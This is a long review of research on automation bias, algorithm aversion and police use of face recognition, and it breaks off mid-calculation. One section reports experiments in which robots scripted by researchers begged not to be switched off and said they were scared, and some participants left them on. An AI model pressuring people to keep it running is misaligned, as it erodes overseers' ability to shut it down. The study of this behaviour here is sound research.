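Matching unfamiliar faces is the task closest to what detectives do. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) gave 376 volunteers pairs of photographs and asked how certain they were that each pair showed the same person. Some volunteers saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people" and believed a computer had made that decision. Others believed a human had made it, and a control group saw no labels. Each pair had one label for half of the volunteers who saw labels and the opposite label for the rest, so the labels were wrong half the time.

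Volunteers who saw no label wrongly matched 19 per cent of the pairs that showed different people. The figure rose to 25 per cent when the computer labelled the pairs "same person" and fell to 17 per cent when it labelled them "different people". A false match by the computer therefore added about six wrong matches per 100 such pairs. If the volunteers had always copied the labels, they would have wrongly matched every pair labelled "same person".

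Two different things could have produced the extra false matches. People might have looked less carefully at the faces, as the attention theory suggests, or they might have looked just as carefully but required less resemblance before saying "same". Signal detection theory separates the two. It measures how well people tell the two kinds of pair apart as

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of same-person pairs that people call the same, F is the share of different-person pairs that they call the same, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. If labels distracted people, d′ should fall. It was 1.39 without labels, 1.24 under "same person" and 1.38 under "different people", and the margins of error overlapped. What did shift was the amount of resemblance that people required. In effect, the computer's label lowered each person's own threshold.

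This counts against the attention theory for this task, although the theory does not predict trouble when people have no time limit and nothing else to do, as was the case for these volunteers. The result also raises doubt about whether the bias has much to do with automation. Volunteers were more likely to distrust other people's ability to identify faces than a computer's (18 per cent against 8), yet labels from either source swayed them equally. If that holds for police work, an officer who repeats a colleague's comparison while knowing the result will be biased too, even if the colleague used no software.

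Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, used a much more accurate aid and told people how accurate it was. Their 129 participants judged 78 pairs of faces, saw the decision of a simulated face recognition system that was right on 92.3 per cent of pairs, and then answered again. The participants' accuracy rose from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent. In total, they changed 1,513 wrong answers to match the system when it was right, and 138 right answers to match it when it was wrong.

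Those 138 are 1.4 per cent of the 10,062 judgements, compared with the pathologists' 7 per cent, but participants had few chances to switch from a right answer to a wrong one. The system was wrong on just six pairs per person, and many participants had got those pairs wrong themselves. Among people who had first been right on a pair the system got wrong, roughly four in ten gave up the correct answer. On the pairs that the system got right, people who had first been wrong changed their answer about half the time. Participants were only slightly better than chance at telling when to follow the system. They had little evidence to judge by, because the faces had already disappeared from the screen.

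The participants still did much worse than the system would have done alone, and most of their remaining mistakes came from overruling it when it was right. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* points out that a person and an algorithm together could in principle do better than either alone, if the person corrected the algorithm's errors and otherwise deferred to it. In the few experiments on matching pairs of faces, people have fallen far short of this. In one, by Fysh and Bindemann, people followed the on-screen labels even though the researchers had told them to ignore them.

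A police search is harder than comparing two photographs, because the software fills the candidate list with lookalikes. Howard and colleagues describe an experiment by White and others in which people compared a probe image with eight candidates selected by an algorithm. They were right less than 70 per cent of the time, and in many of their errors they matched the probe to the wrong person of the same sex, age group and race. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that the algorithm's decision swayed people more when the faces were masked.

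*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, tried to identify aircraft. Each person gave an answer, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. Reliance on the advice depended on how hard the task was, how much people trusted AI in general and whether the adviser was described as highly competent. It also varied with how much people knew about AI, though not linearly.

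### Chatbots

A chatbot can argue for its answer, whereas the aids in the experiments above gave only a label or a number. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. They randomly assigned the physicians to receive either sound chatbot advice on six written cases or advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group scored about 85 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the second about 73 per cent, which shows that the course did not make these doctors immune to the errors. The 12-point gap combines harm from the bad advice with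 the loss of good advice, because nobody worked without advice, as in the mammography experiment.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people solved reasoning puzzles that tempt the solver towards a wrong first answer. Some worked without AI. Others could consult a chatbot if they chose, and did so on more than half of the puzzles. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some puzzles and confidently wrong on others. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered accuracy by about 15 when it was wrong.

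Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of relying on their own intuition or reasoning. But accuracy could also have fallen because the puzzles have wrong answers that look right, so some people may have thought about the chatbot's solution and been persuaded by it. Reminding detectives to study a match will help only those who would otherwise accept it unexamined, not those who study a false match and find it convincing.

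There is better evidence that effort matters. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions while annotating data. They corrected fewer of its errors when making a correction took extra work. This result is expected if people defer to save themselves effort, but not if they defer only because of misplaced trust.

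### Experience

Experienced readers of medical scans resist wrong advice better than beginners do. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, dangerous bulges in the brain's arteries, with and without an AI. Some of the AI's findings were false alarms, such as a harmless widening where two vessels join. The table compares the results on those scans with results from mammography.

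| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | Scans called normal, no AI | Scans called normal, AI false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

All three groups were about equally good at the aneurysm task when they worked alone, so the beginners' trouble was in judging the advice. The very experienced readers' results did not change. But each percentage in the last two columns is based on only 30 readings, and even the best readers of mammograms were wrong more often than right when the AI gave them wrong advice. The false fire warning also misled the airline pilots, despite their long experience.

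Confidence may explain part of the difference. In the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, people whose first answer was a guess gave in to the system's error 33 per cent of the time, compared with 6.7 per cent for those who had been definite. The pathologists with more years in the profession, and those more confident in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI.

The skin experiment suggests that confident experts are often right to ignore the machine. Experts who were unsure of a diagnosis gained 13.4 per cent from the AI's help, while those who were sure gained nothing, mostly because they were already right. Beginners tended to accept the AI's diagnosis when it contradicted their own, even if they had been sure. With a good AI, the least experienced also improved the most. A hospital that gave this tool to its junior doctors would therefore be helping those least able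 to notice when it failed.

It is unclear whether any of this applies to police officers. A radiologist learns from biopsies and later scans whether a reading was right, but an officer may never find out whether a face match was correct. Hua and colleagues note that trained facial examiners reliably beat novices, but that people with years of face-matching experience can be no better than people with none.

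Knowledge of AI is a different kind of expertise, and having a little may be worse than having none. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, while people with some knowledge relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. They compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject.

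In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin later gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, where AI is part of the curriculum. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for members of the public of similar age and education. Their training may explain the difference. But the army also selects its cadets, and the more careful ones may have been more likely to take part, since fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

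### Time pressure

Evidence is mixed on whether hurrying people makes them accept more machine errors, as it should if they lean on machines because they are overloaded. Hua and colleagues showed people each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds. People changed their answers on 17.7 per cent of trials at two seconds and 14.8 per cent at ten, so haste increased reliance. Much of that increase was sensible, because a shorter look made their own first answers worse without affecting the system's.

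The experiment does not establish whether haste also made participants accept more of the system's errors. On the pairs that the system got wrong, their accuracy fell by 44 per cent of its starting level at two seconds, 45 per cent at five and 31 per cent at ten. The difference between speeds was not statistically significant, and the system made only two errors at each speed.

The pathologists had a ten-second countdown on half of their images. They crossed to the wrong side of the 25 per cent line equally often with and without it, 19 times in 280 judgements in each condition. But when they went wrong, they missed the true value by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. They also gave the AI's estimate more weight overall under the countdown. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, wrong answers from the chatbot lowered accuracy whether or not people were short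 of time.

Rosbach and colleagues also cite conflicting earlier studies, one that found more reliance on automation under time pressure and another that found less. Part of the difficulty is that a countdown does not reproduce the time pressure of a busy day well. A hospital pathologist with a pile of samples can decide which ones deserve longer, but a countdown removes that choice. These experiments do not test the attention theory very well, because people had only one task at a time.

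### Setting the harm against the gain

Some of the experiments measured how people performed without advice, with good advice and with bad advice. Their results are enough to calculate how often the advice would have to be wrong before people did better without it.

| Experiment | Change in correct answers, good advice | Change in correct answers, bad advice | Share of bad advice at which the two cancel |
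|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, simulated flight | +13 points | −52 points | 20% |
| Hua and colleagues, faces | +16 points | −18 points | 48% |
| Tschandl and colleagues, skin | +9.5 points (median) | −6.3 points (median) | 60% |
| Shaw and Nave, puzzles | +25 points | −15 points | 63% |

The last column is calculated from the other two and, like the earlier calculation for Skitka's flights, assumes that people's behaviour would stay the same. In the skin experiment, "good advice" means advice from the ordinary AI, which was wrong about a fifth of the time.

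The flight experiment differs from those with puzzles and faces because students without the aid missed almost none of the critical events, so bad advice could make their performance much worse. The puzzles and faces were hard, and following a bad suggestion does little harm to people who would probably have been wrong anyway.

A simple model shows why this matters. Let p be a person's accuracy alone and a the machine's accuracy, and suppose that the person adopts the machine's answer in a share f of cases, with no idea whether it is right. Their accuracy together is (1 − f)p + fa, so the machine changes it by

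f × (a − p).

In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, a was 0.923, p was 0.653 and accuracy rose by 0.136, which makes f about one half. With the figures used earlier, a person who is right 80 per cent of the time alone and adopts half of a tool's answers gains 7.5 points if the tool is 95 per cent accurate and loses 10 points if it is 60 per cent accurate. On this model, over-reliance does no net harm as long as the machine is the better judge, but it becomes dangerous when the machine gets worse and the user's habits stay the same.

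Counting correct answers also treats all errors as equal. In breast screening, a false alarm usually leads to another test, while a missed cancer may be fatal. Following the machine may also help some people and harm others. If a face recognition system makes most of its false matches among Black women, an officer who follows it can become more accurate on average while suspecting more innocent Black women.

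### How far the results carry over to real work

Researchers need plenty of errors to count, so they often make the machine much less accurate than a real product. Suggestions were wrong for 30 per cent of the later mammograms, and half the labels were wrong in the face-matching experiment by Howard and colleagues. Anybody who assumes that a tool that errs in 2 per cent of cases does as much overall harm as the machine in such an experiment will overestimate the tool's harm.

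The share of errors that people accept may be biased in the opposite direction, since Bainbridge's account and the cost model both predict that people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. Kahn and colleagues quote a review in which Lyell and Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A detective using very good software might therefore see few false matches but accept a larger share of them.

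Low stakes create a similar uncertainty. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) points out that many studies that found automation bias used online workers. These workers earn more by finishing quickly, and some were judging matters in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for the bias was much weaker in studies where experts did a task from their own job, and some of these studies found none. However, the pathologists and radiologists above were also experts doing a familiar task, and they followed wrong advice.

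In most of these experiments, people can also check the advice only by looking at the same picture again, whereas a detective can check an alibi. The exception is the flight simulations, where people could have caught the error by glancing at their other instruments but still usually obeyed the machine.

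## Experiments on distrusting machines and switching them off

People also ignore correct advice from machines. In Kahn and colleagues' aircraft task, West Point cadets and members of the public both failed to follow correct advice in about 45 per cent of cases, far more often than they followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues warn that this may reflect people's confidence in their own first answer rather than distrust of the algorithm. Other experiments distinguish between these explanations by changing what people know about a machine, or by telling some of them that the same advice came from a human.

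### People who have seen the machine err

*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey studied it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), through five experiments with a total of 2,367 people. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They read facts about real past students, such as test scores and work experience, and estimated how well each had done, as a percentile of the class. A statistical model made estimates from the same facts.

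Some people first had a practice round of 15 students and learned after each one how far off the model had been, how far off they had been themselves, or both. Others had no practice. Everyone then chose to use either their own estimates or the model's for all of the next ten students. They earned a one-dollar bonus for each estimate within five percentiles of the truth.

People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although its forecasts were more accurate. In the three experiments with students, human errors were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's. In the other two, where people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both the human and the model's results, and 610 of them saw the model do better, yet those who saw both were among the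 least likely to choose the model. Seeing the model's results also made people less likely to choose it when the alternative was a stranger's estimates.

Watching the model make forecasts lowered people's confidence in it, from about 3.1 to 2.6 on a five-point scale in the first experiment. Watching their own larger errors hardly changed their confidence in themselves. People lost confidence in the model partly because they had expected too much of it. In the largest experiment, people who had seen no results thought the model would place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed only six. Some loss of confidence was therefore justified. But people who had equal confidence in the model and the human mostly chose the human, so the model usually had to seem clearly better to be chosen.

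The participants rejected the model after watching 10 or 15 forecasts, not after a single mistake, and the business school model missed by about 23 percentiles on average. Choosing badly also cost them little, about 40 cents in the first experiment. In one of the airline experiments, the effect was not statistically significant among people who had seen the model outperform the human, but it was significant in a repeat with more than twice as many participants.

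People's distrust may depend as much on how obvious a mistake is as on its size. In more recent experiments, people avoided an algorithm more after a blatant mistake than after an equally large one that was harder to spot. They reacted in much the same way to a person who made the blatant mistake, so this reaction may have little to do with machines.

### People who prefer the machine's advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found the opposite pattern. Their method is common in research on advice. A person makes an estimate, sees some advice and then makes a final estimate, and the researchers calculate

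weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If someone guesses that a stranger weighs 70 kg, is advised that the figure is 80 kg and settles on 75 kg, they have given the advice a weight of 0.5, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it.

Logg and colleagues' *Algorithm appreciation* reports experiments in which lay people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. This held for estimates about a picture, the popularity of songs and even whether two people would be attracted to each other. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who make forecasts regularly relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

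These findings conflict less than their names suggest. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had not seen the model perform were also more confident in it than in human forecasters. Aversion appeared when people had seen the model make mistakes and had to let it make all their forecasts or none. Logg and colleagues let people adjust their estimates part of the way towards the advice, and mostly compared an algorithm with another adviser, a comparison that doesn't threaten people's opinion of their own judgement. *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?*, a conference paper, reports that most studies using the advice method find either appreciation or no difference between algorithms and people.

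Neither pattern is the same as over-reliance or under-reliance. A person who weights an algorithm's advice at 0.5 and a human's at 0.3 prefers the algorithm, but still under-relies on it if its estimates are nearly always better.

### When each pattern appears

Reviews published in 2025 find a small average preference for humans that varies a great deal with the situation. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from experiments with 76,142 people and found an average effect of d = −0.21, where

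d = (average response to AI − average response to the alternative) / standard deviation.

If responses follow a bell curve, a gap of this size means that a randomly chosen person responding to the human will be more favourable than one responding to AI about 56 per cent of the time. With no gap, the figure would be 50 per cent. Zehnle and colleagues conclude that resistance to AI depends strongly on context, is changing fast and is often produced by the way researchers study it. Only 67 of the 440 results measured behaviour. The rest mostly concern what people say about AI, which is a poor guide to whether they will check its output.

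*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), another review of many experiments, proposes that people favour AI only if they think it more capable than humans at the task and see no need for the case to be treated individually. Otherwise they favour the human, as one of the researchers explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI*. A patient may therefore reject a diagnostic program that outperforms doctors because it seems to overlook what is unusual about the patient's case. A detective comparing two photographs has less reason to object to software, since the task seems impersonal and the software is good at it. The detective example is an inference from the theory, which concerns people's preferences, not whether they notice errors.

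*In Praise of Computation* found that people were about equally divided when choosing between a human and an algorithm in various settings. Many moved towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many others did not. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025), a review of 32 experiments designed to reduce aversion to algorithms, found a small overall effect of 0.23. Such measures could do harm if a deployer used them on a bad tool, because users would then accept more of its errors.

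### Accepting the advice that fits

People's existing beliefs may also affect how much they trust a machine in a given case. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), call this *selective adherence*. They asked people in the Netherlands to judge teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some people believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. In the first study, with 605 citizens, those who believed it came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those who believed it came from an expert.

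The second study, with 904 citizens, also varied the teachers' ethnic background. People were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. A third study, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find that the teacher's background had this effect. It took place shortly after a scandal over the Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, which may have made civil servants more cautious. The effect may also be less reliable than the second study suggested.

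Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report no automation bias, but they tested whether people follow an algorithm more than they follow an expert. That test would not detect people who defer too much to both. Howard and colleagues found a similar pattern in a face-matching experiment, where labels from a computer and from a person swayed volunteers equally.

Dutch police officers also follow advice selectively. *‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment in which officers used a realistic mock-up of a system that recommends where to police. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. These officers might well reject a faulty recommendation that surprised them, but they would be unlikely to catch one that confirmed a mistaken hunch.

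Giving more credit to advice that agrees with one's own judgement can be perfectly rational. Suppose that an officer and a tool are each right 70 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question and make their errors independently. When they agree, they are right with probability

(0.7 × 0.7) / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 0.84.

The calculation fails if the person and the machine make the same errors. For example, an officer may suspect a man because of his ethnic group, and a tool may have been trained on records of arrests made for that reason. The two may often agree when both are wrong. Their agreement then adds little evidence, although it will probably make the officer more certain.

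### Following a robot out of a fire

All these experiments concern advice. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech tested whether people would follow a faulty robot when their safety seemed to depend on it. The robot first guided volunteers to a meeting room. Computerworld reports that it sometimes went to the wrong room and turned in circles there, and sometimes stopped moving, after which a researcher said it had broken down. The researchers then set off a smoke alarm and filled the corridor with artificial smoke. The robot directed people to an exit they had not used, away from the marked door they had come in through.

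All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although it had just guided half of them badly. Robinette says in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* that the team had expected some people to trust the robot, but not all of them. In smaller trials of other failures, with another 16 volunteers, some people followed the robot even when it pointed towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

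The researchers suspect that people saw the robot as an authority. CBS News reports that they also found people were less likely to trust a faulty robot in non-emergency simulations, so the urgency may have mattered more than the robot. Volunteers may also have guessed that the fire was staged, or assumed that a university would not let a robot lead them into danger. The sample was also small. Even if 11 per cent of people would refuse to follow such a robot, a group of 26 would contain no refusals about one time in 20.

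### Switching off a robot that objects

In two other experiments, people could stop a robot that asked them not to. Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, had people cooperate with a cat-faced robot on a puzzle game for eight minutes. The robot made either clever or stupid suggestions, and it was either polite or pushy. The instructions said that switching it off would permanently erase its memory and personality. When the experimenter told people to switch it off, the robot began to beg them not to, and its speech slowed as they turned the dial.

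In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (2018), Horstmann, Bock and colleagues had 85 people, nearly all students, plan a week and answer questions with a small humanoid robot. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them they could switch it off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot pleaded to stay on and said it was scared.

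| Experiment | What people heard | People | Left the robot on | Average hesitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartneck, clever and polite robot | An instruction to switch off, then begging | 8 | 0 | 34.5 seconds |
| Bartneck, the three other versions | An instruction to switch off, then begging | 30 | 0 | 11.8 to 17.7 seconds |
| Horstmann, robot objects | Permission to switch off, then an objection | 43 | 13 (30%) | 10.0 seconds |
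| Horstmann, robot stays silent | Permission to switch off | 42 | 1 (2%) | 4.7 seconds |

The switch-off times in the two experiments are not comparable because Bartneck and colleagues stopped the clock when the dial reached "off", while Horstmann and colleagues stopped it at the first attempt and left out people who never tried. Bartneck and colleagues urge great care with their results because their groups were so small. Their robot always begged, so they could not tell how much of the delay was due to the begging.

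The difference in outcomes is too large to be luck. If 30 per cent of Bartneck's participants had been inclined to leave the robot on, the chance that all 38 would switch it off would be well below one in 100,000. The robots, games and countries differed, but an obvious possible explanation is that one group was told to switch the robot off and the other was only given the option. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that fits this explanation. When a researcher urged people to give a robot electric shocks, all of them went up to the highest voltage, compared with 40 per cent in a similar experiment with a human victim.

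Some people who left Horstmann's robot on said they felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next, were afraid of doing something wrong, or pointed out that they had been free to choose. Among people who already had a strongly negative attitude to robots, the robot's objection made no detectable difference to how long they hesitated.

### Why people may drop tools that organisations keep

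A student who watches a model make a few bad forecasts may refuse to use it again, while a police force may keep a face search after recording many false matches. But organisations also turn down useful algorithms. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by Dietvorst and colleagues, cites a survey of 240 firms in which many did not use algorithms for forecasting, although firms that used them made fewer errors. (Better-run firms may be more likely to adopt algorithms, so the survey doesn't prove that the algorithms caused the improvement.)

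The difference may come from how people learn of errors. Participants in the aversion experiments saw each forecast next to the correct answer within seconds. A police chief may see only a monthly total, or no total at all, and has probably never watched a false match lead to an arrest. Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to use algorithms more willingly when they do not see the errors. But half the people in Robinette's main experiment had seen the robot fail minutes earlier and followed it anyway, so seeing errors does not always stop people from relying on a machine.

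The experiments give more support to freedom to choose. The follow-up found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) suggests that being able to correct a model gives people a sense of control. A police force whose officers can reject any candidate may feel that it already has such control. Dietvorst's participants also had to choose a forecaster before they could continue, and Horstmann's were told explicitly that they could switch the robot off, whereas nobody has to decide whether to keep a system if its contract renews automatically.

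Another possible reason, based on the cost model, is that participants who chose a bad forecaster bore the losses from its errors themselves, while a police force mostly does not. None of these experiments varied who bore the losses, so they cannot show how much this matters. Researchers could test it by letting people watch an algorithm's mistakes reduce either their own bonus or somebody else's, and then asking whether to keep the algorithm. If this is the main reason, people should keep it longer when somebody else loses the money.

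Habit may also protect established tools. There is evidence that people judge an algorithm's error more harshly than the same error by a human. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) reports two studies, with 1,199 people, of what happens when the algorithm is the conventional way of doing the job. This matters for an organisation that has used a system for years, because its staff may see the software as the normal method and a return to human judgement as a risky experiment.

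### How close the laboratory comes to an organisation's decision

The robot experiments are weak evidence about why a deployer keeps an unfit system. The robots were not presented as faulty, so participants who left one on were not ignoring evidence against it. A participant could also switch the robot off alone and in seconds, without losing a service, breaking a contract or answering to a superior. Face search software does not object to being switched off, although the people who sell it or rely on it may argue hard for keeping it. The closest parallel may be the participants who left the robot on because they feared doing something wrong, since a manager who doesn't know what else depends on a system has a similar reason to leave it running.

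The forecasting experiments come closer, because people compared the machine's record with an alternative and money depended on their choice. But these people had not bought the model, defended it to colleagues or built their work around it. Staw's experiment on escalation of commitment examined responsibility for an earlier choice, but it didn't involve a machine. A better test would give small groups a budget and let them choose a tool. Over several rounds, they would receive reports of its errors, some of which would harm people outside the group. Replacing the tool would cost money, and in half the groups it would stay in use unless somebody proposed stopping it.

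## Inspections, surveys and field studies of users at work

Over-reliance is hard to measure outside the laboratory, so researchers studying people at work tend to measure something close to it, such as whether detectives looked for other evidence before making an arrest, or knew that the rules required them to.

### Face searches by British police

British officials wrote in the *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID* (December 2025) that the police were confident their existing training and practices protected the public from the known bias in their face search system. Officers had many errors to catch, because police chiefs had raised the system's threshold in late 2024 and then lowered it again. The government asked HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, to investigate.

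HMICFRS visited seven police forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April 2026 and reported in November. Its summary, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, describes face search as valuable when police use it appropriately, but says some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a possible match through further enquiries. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes the full report, which says that some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence, not evidence. Experienced investigators generally understood the technology's limits, but in a small number of cases officers relied on it too heavily and took "inappropriate investigative action".

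Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that inexperienced officers are also more likely to request a search, so they make up a larger share of requests than of officers. Their mistake differs from that of the inexperienced radiologists who followed wrong advice about mammograms. An officer who believes that a match is evidence will act on it as they would on a fingerprint, even without a tendency to favour machines. This is still over-reliance, but the cause may be ignorance of a rule, which is much easier to correct than automation bias.

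Nobody can calculate a rate from the "small number of cases". British police make more than 300,000 of these search requests a year, so even a rate of one improper action per 1,000 requests would mean more than 300 cases a year. Inspectors who visit a few forces would see hardly any of them. The forces could not supply the figure either, because they often had too little information to know what their searches contributed to investigations. HMICFRS could not establish whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

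Each police force must audit 1 per cent of its face search records, a check that should catch improper searches. LBC reports the results, which the National Police Chiefs' Council collected.

| What the force did | Number of forces |
|---|---|
| Audited more than the required 1% | 10 |
| Audited the required number | 2 |
| Appointed no auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor who could not access the database | 2 |
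| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

Only 12 of the 43 forces demonstrably met the requirement, and ten of those did more than they had to. Some of the 22 in the last row may have done the audits but not reported them.

An audit of 1 per cent also reveals little in a small force. Several forces made fewer than 1,000 requests in the year to March 2026, while two made more than 25,000. Suppose that one search in 100 leads to improper action and that the auditor always recognises it. A force with 1,000 searches audits ten, and the chance that none of the ten is improper is

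0.99^10 ≈ 0.90.

A force with 25,000 searches audits 250 of them and has only about an 8 per cent chance of finding nothing. A clean audit is therefore fairly reassuring in London but almost uninformative in a small rural force.

*Facial recognition in policing*, from the data protection regulator, the ICO, describes audits of five forces that found inconsistent compliance with data protection law. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* reports that Greater Manchester Police was rated "limited" for its searches of stored images because it had no policy for using the national database and had not defined who was responsible for what. The force had run 5,290 face searches on that database in 2023–24, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*.

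Audits like these are better at finding missing policies than at finding careless decisions. Detectives may ignore an excellent policy, or always check even though their force has none. Inspectors also announce their visits, which gives staff some reason to be more careful than usual.

### What database users know

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for the police, published a survey of 779 users of the Police National Database at the same time as the inspection. A face match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but Biometric Update reports that roughly a third of officers thought it did or were unsure. Nearly two-thirds of those surveyed could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year.

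Only 13 per cent of eligible users answered, which implies about 6,000 eligible users in total. The true share who were wrong or unsure about the rule could be anywhere from about 4 per cent, if every non-respondent knew it, to about 91 per cent, if none did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range shows how much the result depends on assuming that respondents were typical. Officers interested in the technology may have been more likely to answer, which would make the results too flattering. Or the survey may have attracted officers who were annoyed at their lack of training.

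The training question also relies on memory and covers only one year, so someone who took a thorough course 18 months earlier would count among those who recalled no training.

The survey also covered only people with access to the database. The investigator who receives a candidate's name and decides whether to arrest may never have used the database. Most existing guidance and training is for operators, so investigators may well know less than the survey suggests.

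Knowing the rule does not guarantee that somebody will follow it. The airline pilots who obeyed a false engine-fire warning agreed afterwards that the warning alone was not enough. Conversely, a detective who wrongly thinks that a match is evidence may still check the suspect's alibi because detectives routinely do so. To learn how investigators respond to matches, a force would have to record what they did after each one. Computer Weekly quotes a call for similar monitoring of how often users defer to an advisory tool and in what circumstances they decide otherwise.

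### Arrest records in the United States

For *Arrested by AI* (2025), Washington Post reporters identified 75 US police departments that use facial recognition and obtained records from 40 of them on cases in which it had led to arrests. The records of 17 departments were too vague to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Fifteen of the other 23 had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, and in most cases this broke the department's own policy. One police report described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match".

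The figure of 15 out of 23 is a share of departments, not of arrests, so a department that made one such arrest in five years counts the same as one that made them every week. Another 17 departments had vague records. The share among all 40 would be 38 per cent if none of the 17 had made such an arrest and 80 per cent if they all had. The 35 departments that shared nothing could be better or worse than the rest, and a department with damaging records has a reason to withhold them.

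The records also cover only searches that led to arrests, which probably makes police look worse than they are. If a detective confirmed that a candidate had been at work and dropped him, the case would not appear. The review is therefore good evidence that over-reliance happens in many places despite rules against it, but it cannot show what share of false matches officers catch. Better disclosure would help. *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (The Washington Post, 2024) drew on records of more than 1,000 investigations and found that many of the people arrested never learned that software had picked them out.

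A person arrested without independent evidence may still be guilty. Police in Florence, Kentucky, made four such arrests. One person pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were still pending when the article appeared. A detective who arrests someone on a match alone has over-relied on it even if the suspect turns out to be guilty, because the detective had no good way of knowing that.

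The Post also studied eight people whom police had wrongfully arrested after a face search. According to Lazzaro (2025), in *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased*, officers did not check alibis in six cases, failed to collect key evidence in five, ignored the suspect's physical characteristics in three and ignored contradictory evidence in two. These figures are not enough to establish that skipping checks caused the wrongful arrests, because nobody has counted how often officers skip the same checks when they arrest the right person.

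Online Journalism Awards' *Arrested by AI*, a summary of the investigation, explains that police often "confirmed" a match by comparing the faces themselves or by showing a witness a set of photographs. Neither check is independent of the software, because the algorithm picked the man for his resemblance to the person in the footage, and an officer or a witness will probably see the same resemblance.

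An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that a candidate has a 20 per cent chance of being the culprit. A witness who has not been influenced, and who would pick a guilty man 90 per cent of the time and a random innocent man 10 per cent of the time, picks him. The probability that he is guilty rises to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69.

If he is on the list because he closely resembles the culprit, the witness might pick him 60 per cent of the time even when he is innocent. The probability then rises only to

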